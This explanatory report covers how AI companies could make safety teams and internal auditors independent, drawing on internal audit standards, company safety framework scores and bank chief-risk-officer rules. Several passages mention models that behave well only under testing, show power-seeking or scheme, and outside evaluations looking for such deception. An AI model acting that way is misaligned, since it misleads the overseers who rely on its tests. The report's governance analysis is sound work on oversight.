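# Independent safety oversight inside AI companies and its precedents in nuclear power, medicines, banking and aviation

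## What independence means inside a company

AI companies employ people to judge whether the companies' own models are safe to release. The largest companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build general-purpose systems usually called frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. A new frontier model can turn out to have abilities that nobody planned, such as finding flaws in other people's software or giving useful instructions for a biological weapon. So before a release, staff test for such abilities, check whether the safeguards hold and advise on whether to go ahead. Companies give these teams names such as preparedness, alignment, safeguards and responsibility. The general term "safety function" covers all staff whose job is to assess and limit the dangers of the company's products.

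The company pays the safety function, promotes its staff and supplies its computers, but the safety function's work may delay the company's plans. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains how this affects judgement. The leading developers had all published policies that committed them to pause if their safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause would be very expensive for a developer, so the people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough have a strong incentive to find that they are. The researchers who test a model during training are often the ones who built it. Schuett argues that people in this position may play down a worrying result without noticing.

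Nuclear operators, drug manufacturers, banks and airlines have the same conflict of interest, and over several decades they have tried to remedy it with offices, committees, budgets and legal duties. Most proposals for AI companies draw on these remedies.

### Independence, authority, competence and outside status

A safety function is independent if it can reach a safety judgement, report it and stand by it, and people who dislike the judgement can't suppress it or punish those who made it. The function needs information, staff and computing capacity to reach a judgement, and a way to report it to someone who ranks above the managers who want to launch. Its staff also need protection from losing their jobs over a judgement, or they won't stand by it for long.

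Authority, the power to stop a release, is different from independence. An adviser can be entirely independent without having a veto. An executive with a veto can still lack independence if the person whose launch it would block can also fire the executive, and an executive who expects to be fired for using a veto will seldom use it.

Competence, the ability to judge correctly, is also separate from independence and often conflicts with it. The people who understand a new model best have spent months building it, and people further from the project tend to know less about it. Schuett concedes that the value of internal auditors depends on whether they can recognise bad practices, and that senior management can capture them.

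An outside reviewer works for another organisation but is not necessarily independent, because the company may choose the reviewer, pay its fee and decide how much of the model to show it. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has evaluated models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett treats METR as an external auditor, but he notes that other scholars count any reviewer with a contract as internal, which would include METR.

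### A launch three weeks away

A hypothetical AI company has announced a new model and set a launch date. Three weeks before the launch, the head of safety learns that a tester, with some persistence, got the model to help plan an attack on industrial control software, which the previous model could not do. Her team thinks fixing and retesting the model will take a month, and she asks the chief executive for that month. Customers have signed contracts, and a competitor may release first. The engineers who built the safeguards think the result is a fluke, and they may be right.

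Management can defeat her request in four ways.

The company can dismiss its head of safety. It can also remove her later and less openly, through a reorganisation or a transfer to a post with a better title and no staff. Most of the pressure comes from expecting this to happen. A safety head whose predecessor left soon after writing a memo to request more time may ask for a week when she needs a month, or may not ask at all.

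A company can deprive its safety team of resources. This usually happens before a model's launch, in a budget round that nobody connected with any particular model. A team with too few people or too little computing capacity does not finish its tests, so it has no bad results to report, and to senior managers this looks like evidence that the model is safe.

A company can withhold information from its safety head, or withhold her findings from the directors. The product group may not tell her that the model will ship with access to users' files, which changes the risk she is supposed to assess. Her four-page memo may reach the directors as one line under "open items".

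The company can also overrule the advice, as when the chief executive reads the memo, disagrees and launches on schedule. Unlike the other three, an override may be the correct decision. Somebody has to decide whether a month's delay is worthwhile, and a safety function that won every argument would in effect be running the company. For the safety function to remain independent, the person who overrules it must have seen the whole objection, and the objector must still have her post and budget when the next model comes along.

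Any proposed safeguard can be tested against all four, because a measure that blocks one may leave the others open. For example, a rule against dismissal does little for a team that has no computers, and a reserved budget does not get the team's memo past the chief executive's office.

### The board, the three lines and assurance

The board of directors is the obvious place to take an objection over the chief executive's head. It sets the company's strategic priorities, is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace senior executives. The board does much of its detailed work in committees, which are small groups of directors assigned to a particular subject. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the company's internal checks, and a risk committee, where one exists, oversees the risks the company runs.

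One weakness of boards is that non-executive directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party is responsible for a task and another, who knows more, performs it. His example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several directors then had to resign. The directors reportedly believed that Altman had withheld important information from them. The episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows, though Schuett treats the reports with caution and does not claim that better internal checks would have changed the outcome.

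Large companies commonly address this problem with the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The people who make and sell the product are the first line, and they are responsible for managing the risks they create. The second line supplies specialist knowledge, sets and monitors limits, and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in operations. It examines the other two and reports to the board, typically through the board's audit committee. In the launch case, the research and product teams are the first line and the safety head belongs in the second. An internal auditor would check whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires, whether anyone dropped an awkward result, and whether the paper that reached the directors matched the safety head's memo. The auditor would not necessarily repeat her tests.

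The auditor supplies assurance, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. A safety head who says the model is dangerous is giving a risk assessment, whereas assurance would be someone else's statement that her way of assessing risk is sound. Banks give these tasks to different executives. The chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the bank is running, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

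Schuett cites critics of the model, but also a judgement that no other risk management system is as carefully worked out. In practice, the most common failure is that the lines overlap. AI companies are prone to this because one team may both build a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers, and report on whether it works. Building the safeguard puts the team in the first line, but the board may mistake it for the second line when it reports.

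European rules now push companies towards a similar division. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, signatories should assign separate responsibilities for owning the most serious risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, for assurance, and for oversight by a board committee or another suitable independent body. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a periodic grading of AI companies by a panel of experts, the code also calls for the people with these responsibilities to have adequate staff, money and computing resources. Under the code, companies can decide how to build the assurance role, and Gomez and colleagues point out that they may hire outsiders to fill it.

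### What outside testing leaves uncovered

If the conflict of interest comes from employment, using outside evaluators could remedy it, and developers already do this. METR tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, while certification firms check information security against recognised standards. In their December 2025 review, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that these checks went beyond narrow technical claims to cover the company's governance, its organisational controls or its compliance with its own safety policy. The checks also largely left out the use of new models inside the company before release, although an unreleased model can already do harm if an employee misuses it, a thief copies it or the model itself acts in damaging ways.

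An outside tester in the launch case could well confirm the bad result, which would strengthen the safety head's case. But the tester would not see the budget round that cut her team or the line under "open items", and could not count on being able to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies and found no commitment by any of them to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

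### What twelve companies had put in writing by late 2025

That last finding comes from the most detailed comparison available of what AI companies promise. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks and who makes the decisions. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, one of which is governance. They scored each criterion on a seven-level scale from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and gave "we may" a lower score than "we will". One researcher first scored governance, another scored the remaining groups, and two more reviewed every score for consistency.

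The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each governance criterion would have scored 75%. That gap was larger than in any other group of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies need to adopt existing governance practices more than invent new ones, since risk committees and internal auditors have long been used elsewhere, whereas nobody yet knows how to quantify the risk of an AI catastrophe.

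| What the framework should establish | Highest score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | four at 50%, two at 10% |
| An executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| A body that challenges management | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | seven at 10% or below |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | 50% (Microsoft) | two at 25%, two at 10%, seven at 0% |
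| A board risk committee | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | Anthropic at 25%, nine at 10% or below |

The companies documented who makes decisions fairly well, but were much worse at documenting who may challenge the decision-maker. The median score for an executive risk officer was 0%, and the one high score, Anthropic's, is ambiguous. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and deployment and also oversees compliance with the policy, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged in the first line or the second. OpenAI's score for challenge is based on its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may make decisions without the group's participation. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for a board committee with responsibility for risk.

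A zero for internal audit means that the company's framework gives internal auditors no part in checking how the company handles catastrophic AI risk. The company may still have internal auditors. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA, which are among the seven, very probably do, because internal audit is standard at listed companies.

The main limit of the exercise is that it scores published documents, not practice. A company with sound habits and a terse framework will look worse than it is. Others can look better than they are, and Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the customary report on its testing. The scores record whether a provision exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn full marks for an external auditor who knows nothing about AI. Reasonable scorers might also disagree about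 what counts as "partially addressed". The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance.

The five best-known developers had been scored earlier on closely matching criteria. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a score sheet that gave xAI 23% for governance and Google DeepMind 16%. In the later study, they scored 16% and 12%. Differences in scoring could explain gaps of that size, but some of the wording in the frameworks had become looser. Google DeepMind's previous framework named three internal councils that might review its response plans. The revised version replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

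### The position in mid-2026

No one has since repeated the scoring on the same scale. The nearest update is the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and describes the arrangements at nine companies in words. Four of them (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had published no safety framework. For the other five, readers can use the index to trace on paper where a request for a month's delay would go.

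xAI's framework does not specify who makes deployment decisions and names no oversight body. Google DeepMind's framework refers to governance bodies but does not identify a decision-maker. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which of those bodies, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

At OpenAI the request would go to the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders may reject the group's recommendation, but a board committee can reverse their decision. The index recommends that OpenAI remove the leaders' power to override the group. That would give the group authority but would not by itself make it independent, because its members would still be OpenAI employees.

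Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the scoring closed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the new version dropped the company's commitment to pause but kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power to elect some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks. Williams and Freund thought the company could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or the board's consent before it deploys models above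 a certain level of capability. Those two promises would bear directly on whether the company can starve the safety team of resources or overrule its advice.

Meta's April 2026 framework is the most explicit about the chain of command. A Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments and can ask for more testing. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director, commits to ensuring the director has enough staff, money and computing capacity, and approves the launch. A director who wanted to delay a launch for more testing would therefore have to ask the person responsible for the director's budget. The framework describes no internal or external audit function to check that officer's decision.

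## How internal auditors report to the board

Internal auditors have much the same problem as Meta's risk director, because they examine the work of managers who might otherwise control their budgets and careers. Their profession's remedy is dual reporting, in which the head of internal audit answers to the board on substance, appointment and budget, and to an executive on day-to-day administration. Schuett wants AI companies to have auditors who report this way, as do Gomez and colleagues. A company could also have its head of safety report this way, although that job differs from an auditor's.

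### Who decides what

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) describe an arrangement that starts with a charter defining what the auditors may examine and to whom they report. The head of internal audit drafts the charter, the executives comment on it, and the board approves it. Auditors should have unrestricted access to records, staff and premises. If the charter grants that access, a manager who withholds a file is violating a rule the board approved, as well as refusing the auditor's request.

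The board also authorises the head's appointment. The standards encourage directors to read the candidates' CVs and join the interviews, so that they do more than confirm the chief executive's choice. The head assesses the company's risks at least once a year and proposes an audit plan. The board approves the plan, budget and staffing. The auditors then carry out the audits and send their conclusions to the directors and executives.

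| Matter | The board | The executives |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | approves it | comment on the draft |
| Appointment and removal | authorises both | advise |
| Pay and performance review | advises | decide |
| Audit plan, budget and staffing | approves them | receive the plan and budget |
| Findings | receives them directly | receive them too |
| Disputes over findings | decides whether to step in | argue their side |

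Pay is the weak point in the head of internal audit's protection from management. The chief executive needs the board's authority to dismiss the head of internal audit, but only has to consult the directors before writing a poor performance review and awarding a small bonus.

If the head of internal audit and the executives disagree about an audit's scope or findings in a way that could hamper the auditors' work, the profession's rules require the head to give the board the facts, so that the directors can consider whether to intervene. Because the rules require this report, it is harder for the chief executive to treat it as disloyalty.

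The Institute considers it leading practice for the head of internal audit to report to the chief executive on administrative matters. More junior executives have departments of their own to protect. For example, a head who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer runs, is checking their own boss's work. Once a year, the head must confirm to the board that the audit function is independent and report any incidents that may have compromised its independence. The Institute's examples include managers pressing auditors to change a finding and budget cuts that prevent auditors from doing what their charter requires.

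The Institute can hold auditors to these standards but can't give orders to a company's directors, so it describes the board's and the executives' parts as "essential conditions". Directors who reject one of these conditions face no penalty, but the head of internal audit must explain to them, with examples, how this may affect the auditors' work. If they still refuse, the head should record their reasons and make the record available to the outside assessor who reviews the audit function.

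A company with more than one governing body must also decide which one counts as "the board". Anthropic, for example, would have to decide whether its auditors report to the directors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or both.

A stock exchange has more leverage over directors because companies must accept its rules to list their shares. According to Dunshee's *IPOs* (2026), every company on the New York Stock Exchange must have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. The company may hire an outside firm to do this, but not the firm that audits its accounts. A newly listed company has one year to comply.

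In July 2026 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to let it give newly listed companies five years instead of one to set up internal audit. It argued that new public companies have too many other obligations, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires checks on their internal controls, and that its rival Nasdaq doesn't require internal audit at all. The Institute of Internal Auditors urged the SEC to refuse (Cohn, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, 2026). Most of the more than 100 comment letters also opposed or questioned the change, although internal auditors have an interest in the outcome (CFO Brew, *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition*). The SEC has 45 days from official publication to decide, or up to 90 if it extends the deadline (Goodwin, *NYSE Seeks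 to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years*, 2026).

An AI company that goes public can therefore avoid the requirement by listing on Nasdaq, and under the proposal it could delay compliance for five years if it listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The Sarbanes-Oxley checks would not fill the gap, because they cover financial reporting and not tests for dangerous capabilities. Even a company that complies fully might have its auditors spend all their time on the accounts.

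### Private sessions

A private session is a meeting between a board committee and the head of a control function without management present. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet separately and periodically with management, with the internal auditors and with the outside auditors. According to the commentary in the rule text filed with the SEC, separate sessions may be better than joint ones at bringing up problems that need the committee's attention.

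The directors' private session with the head of internal audit often follows an ordinary board meeting, once the executives have left. The directors can ask whether anyone has kept the auditors away from records or people, narrowed an audit the board had approved, or pressed them to soften a finding. They can also ask which findings management disputed, and whether the chief executive's earlier presentation left anything out.

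These sessions should be routine. If the head of internal audit has to request one, the chief executive will probably hear of it and assume that the head has a complaint. Knowing this, the head will ask only when the evidence is overwhelming, and the directors will miss the early, uncertain warnings, which are the ones they could do most about. When a session takes place every quarter, the chief executive has no reason to assume that it was prompted by a complaint. The directors also get to know the head in quiet periods, so they can better judge how worried the head is when something goes wrong.

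The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that the head of internal audit meet privately with the board at least once a year, and regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. It also expects the head to tell senior management about these discussions, unless they concern something like an executive's own misconduct. Meeting privately stops executives from steering the conversation, but an audit head who must tell them about it afterwards may still choose words carefully.

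### Whether auditors are more candid with directors

In an experiment reported in *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010), internal auditors were less frank with the board's audit committee than with management, the opposite of what dual reporting is meant to achieve. The 172 experienced auditors who took part assessed the risk of fraud at a company, some for its audit committee and others for its management. Those who had to report a high risk to the committee perceived more personal threats than those who reported to management, and they responded by lowering their risk ratings.

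One possible explanation is that a high rating has larger consequences when directors receive it. The committee may order an investigation, and the executives, who still decide the auditor's pay, will know who prompted it. A manager who receives the same rating can deal with it quietly.

The experiment doesn't establish that auditors should report to management. It measured the auditors' ratings, not what companies did about them, and a frank rating achieves little if it reaches only the manager of the department it concerns. The auditors were also judging a hypothetical case, with no job of their own at stake. Still, the result is a good reason not to have someone report only to the board.

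Under the Institute's standards, the board should agree in advance with the head of internal audit which kinds of issue must go to the directors, such as a risk above the level they have said they will accept. This might reduce the pressure. The head would pass on a bad result because it meets the agreed criteria, so the executives would have less reason to take it as a personal accusation. Norman and colleagues did not test this remedy.

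Independence also seems to do little good without competence. In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) surveyed heads of internal audit at large American companies and compared their answers with abnormal accruals in the companies' accounts. These are adjustments to profit that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain, and they may be a sign of manipulation. Internal audit was associated with better financial reporting only where the auditors were both independent and competent. However, companies that hire good auditors may also keep honest accounts for other reasons. The same caution applies to the research Schuett cites linking internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance.

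AI companies could make their internal auditors independent with a board resolution, but they would have to search hard for competent ones. Schuett notes that few people know both AI and internal auditing. He suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing, since neither route is clearly better.

### Schuett's case for auditors at AI companies

Many of Schuett's proposals for auditors concern the tests that companies run on their models. A company may never have tested for a particular dangerous ability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out through industry bodies which tests other developers run. Laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use, and auditors could check this by trying to predict later results from early ones. They could sit in when researchers discuss a worrying result and challenge convenient interpretations.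 Most tests record only how a model behaves, which would be misleading if a model could behave well just for the test. Auditors with enough technical skill might look for such deception themselves.

Auditors could also hire outsiders to attack the company's computer systems to find weaknesses. They could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether people take the company's safety framework seriously or only meet its formal requirements. Without these checks, directors may believe that the framework works when parts of it don't yet exist.

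Schuett would also let staff bring concerns to the auditors in confidence. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors don't answer to the research lead, and they can take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. He acknowledges this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

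Some of these tasks would fit the role poorly. An auditor who devises new tests for deception is doing safety research, and someone else would then have to audit those tests. Checking whether the company follows its own framework suits the profession's methods much better.

Schuett acknowledges that senior researchers may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, or oppose them for fear of what they will discover. Audits can also delay launches. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, which might have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in the company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could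 see those mistakes at once. A company has less commercial reason to delay a launch when the harm may never happen or would fall mainly on other people.

Because senior managers may still capture the auditors by informal means, he wants outside auditors and independent testers to work alongside them.

### Scope, sourcing, frequency and access

Schuett leaves open how a company would set up its audit function. Gomez and colleagues compare the options for what auditors should examine, who should employ them, how often they should work and what they should be allowed to see. Their ratings of cost and risk are informed judgements based on other industries, not measurements from AI companies.

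Auditors can examine the model itself, the technical systems around it, or how people make decisions about it. An audit of the model checks, for instance, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as users find new ways round the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover, for example, who can use an unreleased model and whether monitoring would catch an attack. They can use established computer security methods and stay valid for longer. They can show whether the company would notice someone bypassing its safeguards, but not how often people succeed.

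A governance audit checks whether the right people make decisions with the right information. It is the cheapest option, causes the least delay, and is the most likely to uncover a shortened memo or a decision that skipped a required sign-off. But it can miss bad engineering when the paperwork is good. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident procedures but failed to fix known software flaws before attackers exploited them in 2017. They conclude that governance audits need support from technical evidence.

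In-house auditors know the company, can follow up on their findings and keep secrets within its security perimeter. Outsiders may still doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. Auditors who come from the safety team may have to check controls they recently helped design, so they need a cooling-off period first.

An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive material with it, and the firm may soften its findings if it also hopes to sell the company consultancy or software. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a permanent head of internal audit controls the plan, hires outside specialists for particular jobs, and can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. The mixture needs more coordination, and each side may assume the other has checked something. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows.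 The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they would take time from the safety staff who must answer auditors' questions. Companies could reserve quarterly audits for fast-changing risks and for the period after a serious incident. Unscheduled reviews can respond to a sudden problem and provide narrower assurance within six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously on access logs, for example, but they are expensive to build and someone must audit the checking software.

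Annual audits suit governance best, because reporting lines and decision rights change more slowly than models. Even so, they can change within a year at a fast-growing company such as Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025.

Auditors' conclusions depend on what they can see. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, and written procedures show how it plans to do it. Interviews and incident records show whether people follow the procedures, and logs, test results and the model itself show whether the technical safeguards work. The most revealing material is generally also the most dangerous to leak. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the company's safeguards.

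Companies have tried compromises with outside reviewers. METR assessed OpenAI's method for testing an open model, gpt-oss-120b, from documents, without access to the weights. Apollo Research got limited, temporary access to the reasoning traces of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to look for scheming. Both arrangements allowed useful but narrow conclusions. If a company refuses even restricted access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain what the missing evidence might have changed.

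### Whether the head of safety should have the auditor's reporting line

Unlike an internal auditor, a head of safety chooses the tests, often helps design the safeguards, and recommends whether to launch. She needs as much protection from management as an auditor does, but she also has a stake in her own work.

Dual reporting would give her several advantages. The chief executive would need the board's authority to dismiss her, though how well this protected her would depend on the rules for removal. The board would approve her budget. She would meet the directors regularly without the executives present, and she would have a duty to tell them about serious disagreements.

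A head of safety would not be impartial about a filter that her own team had built. The Institute of Internal Auditors has a rule for heads of internal audit who take on other duties, such as compliance. If auditors would normally examine that work, the company must find another source of assurance, such as an outside provider that reports independently to the board. If the duties are temporary, an independent third party must provide assurance during that time and for 12 months afterwards. By the same reasoning, a head of safety who designs safeguards can tell the board how dangerous she thinks a model is, but someone else must assure the directors that her safeguards work.

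The company could instead leave her under the chief executive and have an auditor who reports to the board examine her work. The auditor could discover that she lacked staff, or that someone had cut her findings from the board papers. But auditors mostly review past events, and the report might arrive months after she had been overruled or lost her job. An auditor who checks procedures might also conclude that the company ran every test its policy required, but miss that the tests were too easy.

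It is better to give the head of safety the auditor's protections and access to the board, and also have a separate head of internal audit examine the safety function along with the rest of the company. A small company could appoint one permanent head of internal audit and hire specialists when needed.

Direct access to the board creates a bigger problem for a head of safety than for an auditor. Auditors can demand records even from people who dislike them, but a head of safety relies on engineers to tell her about odd results before anyone writes them down. Engineers may tell her less if they expect their remarks to reach the directors. Schuett notes that some AI companies already seem to have a divide between product and safety teams. The head of safety would have to tell engineers which problems she must take to the board and which she can settle with them.

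### The launch case under dual reporting

Suppose a safety test goes badly three weeks before a launch, and the chief executive refuses the head of safety's request for a month's delay. If she reports only to him, the directors may read one line about it under "open items". Under dual reporting, where she also reports to the board, she sends the directors her whole memo and he sends his reply. Neither of them can withhold the test result, because it meets the reporting criteria that the board agreed with her the previous year.

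The next private session may be five weeks away, and customers will be using the model by then. She therefore needs to reach the committee chair between meetings, as the Institute's standards expect heads of internal audit to do. The call will still alarm the chief executive, but it will be easier to make if she and the chair already speak every quarter.

The head of internal audit can't settle the technical dispute in time, because even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, twice as long as the company has. Simpler checks, such as comparing the board papers with her memo, take only a day or two. An audit earlier in the year might also have found that the team had too few people to test the model properly, while there was still time to hire more.

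The directors must then decide whether to believe the head of safety, who considers the model dangerous, or the engineers, who think the result is a fluke. Few of the directors may be able to judge the test themselves. They could delay the launch, ask an outside tester for a second opinion or accept the chief executive's view. If they accept his view, the head of safety keeps her post, and the chief executive writes her performance review later that year.

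## The bank chief risk officer and rank within management

The chief risk officer (CRO) of a large bank monitors how much risk the bank is taking and challenges risky decisions before they are final. The CRO does not run a business that earns money. An internal auditor mostly examines past decisions, whereas a CRO takes part while executives are still planning a product or a loan. The CRO is therefore a closer model than the auditor for a head of safety at an AI company who has three weeks before a launch.

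### How limits, escalation and challenge work

International guidance on the post comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national bank supervisors agree on common standards. Under its *Corporate governance* (2026), the board works with senior management and the CRO to set the bank's risk appetite in advance. This is the total amount and types of risk the bank is willing to take. It must stay within the bank's risk capacity, the most risk the bank could bear given its capital, controls and regulators' demands. The CRO then translates the appetite into limits for each business.

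Suppose a board decides that a severe market fall must not cost the bank more than $600 million. The CRO's staff divide that sum among the businesses, and the desk that deals with hedge funds gets $50 million. A few months later, the desk's estimated loss in such a fall reaches $58 million. Its managers think the estimate is too pessimistic, and they may be right, but the desk has still breached its limit. They must reduce the position or get permission to keep it.

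The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has guidelines for handling breaches of a bank's risk limits. The bank should decide beforehand how to rank breaches by severity and whom to tell about each kind, including the board and the OCC itself. It must describe in writing how it will resolve each breach. Managers should face consequences that depend on the size and frequency of their breaches. The OCC also wants the limits set low enough that managers and directors reduce risk before the bank is in danger.

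Even when there has been no breach, the OCC expects the risk staff to tell both the chief executive and the board or its risk committee if they disagree significantly with a business over a risk. If they disagree with the chief executive, they must tell the board or the committee. They must also report a chief executive who ignores the bank's risk rules or lets the businesses ignore them. Because reporting disagreements is part of the job, the CRO doesn't have to decide whether one is serious enough to justify disloyalty.

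### Inside management, apart from the business lines

The Basel Committee expects the CRO to take part in strategic planning, decisions on new products and the design of pay schemes. Someone outside management would hear about most of these after others had made the important choices. A CRO who attends the meetings can ask for a smaller position or a later start while the change is still easy to make.

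The CRO must stay out of the businesses that earn revenue. A CRO with sales targets would gain from the risks the job exists to restrain. The Basel Committee also opposes "dual hatting", in which the finance chief, the operating chief or another senior manager doubles as CRO. It accepts some combined roles at small banks, provided they don't weaken the bank's checks and balances.

Some CROs sit on the committee that approves large loans, where they learn a great deal about how the bank lends. But a CRO who has voted for a loan may later hesitate to criticise it. Some banks therefore give the CRO only the power to veto loans, so that the CRO never has to vote for one.

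Risk managers also need to understand the businesses, and some banks rotate staff between the businesses and risk management. The Basel Committee sees benefits in this but says risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. An AI company could apply the same rule to a safety team that recruits from the group that trained a model.

### The rules and their amendments

The Basel Committee's guidance is based on principles it issued in July 2015 as *Corporate governance principles for banks* and republished in January 2026 as part of a consolidated set. National authorities decide how to apply them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY covers large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), and the OCC's "heightened standards" cover large national banks.

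| | Basel Committee | Regulation YY | OCC heightened standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | a senior manager with enough stature and no other executive role | an executive with experience of risk at large, complex firms | one level below the chief executive |
| Reporting | directly to the board or its risk committee | directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive | unrestricted access to the board and its committees |
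| Pay | the board or risk committee approves it | must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | the board or risk committee approves it |
| Contact with directors | can meet them without executives present | reports to the risk committee at least quarterly | must report disagreements with the chief executive |

The Basel Committee and the OCC also want the board or its risk committee to approve a CRO's removal.

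Under Regulation YY, the CRO reports to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The CRO must report risk-management deficiencies to the committee and resolve them promptly (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), and resolving them would be hard without the chief executive's support. At the largest holding companies, the committee must be independent and responsible only for risk management (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), so its meetings don't also have to cover the accounts and the auditors' fees.

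The regulation's version for foreign banks, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires their US CRO to work in the United States and report to both a US risk committee and the group's global CRO. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, could use a similar arrangement. Its head of safety would work beside the researchers but also report to someone at Alphabet who did not depend on DeepMind's launches.

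In December 2025, the OCC proposed in the Federal Register (2025) to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of institutions covered from 38 to eight. The OCC argued that the standards were so prescriptive that the burden was justified only for the largest and most complex banks, and that other banks would manage risk better with frameworks they designed themselves. It also asked whether to rescind the standards altogether. The $50 billion threshold was still in force in late August 2026.

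The reporting and pay clauses in Regulation YY still had their 2019 wording in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. However, the Federal Reserve plans to consider new asset thresholds for its stricter rules later in 2026, with adjustments every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*.

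On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, finalised a rule that also affects what examiners can do about a weak CRO. The rule, which takes effect on 2 November, ties formal criticism of a bank mainly to material financial harm or violations of law. The National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) reports that examiners may still mention lesser weaknesses, but the bank need not correct them or show them to its board. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) notes that the rule's definition of financial harm covers capital, earnings and liquidity, among other things, but leaves out the quality of management. An examiner who finds that a CRO has lost influence may therefore have to show that the bank is likely to lose money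 as a result.

### What studies of banks found

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared just over 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010, using an index of the strength of each bank's risk function. The index rose if the bank had a chief risk officer (CRO), if the CRO was an executive officer and one of the five best-paid executives, and if the CRO's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also reflected how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

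Their main outcome was tail risk, the size of rare but severe losses, which they measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share performance during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

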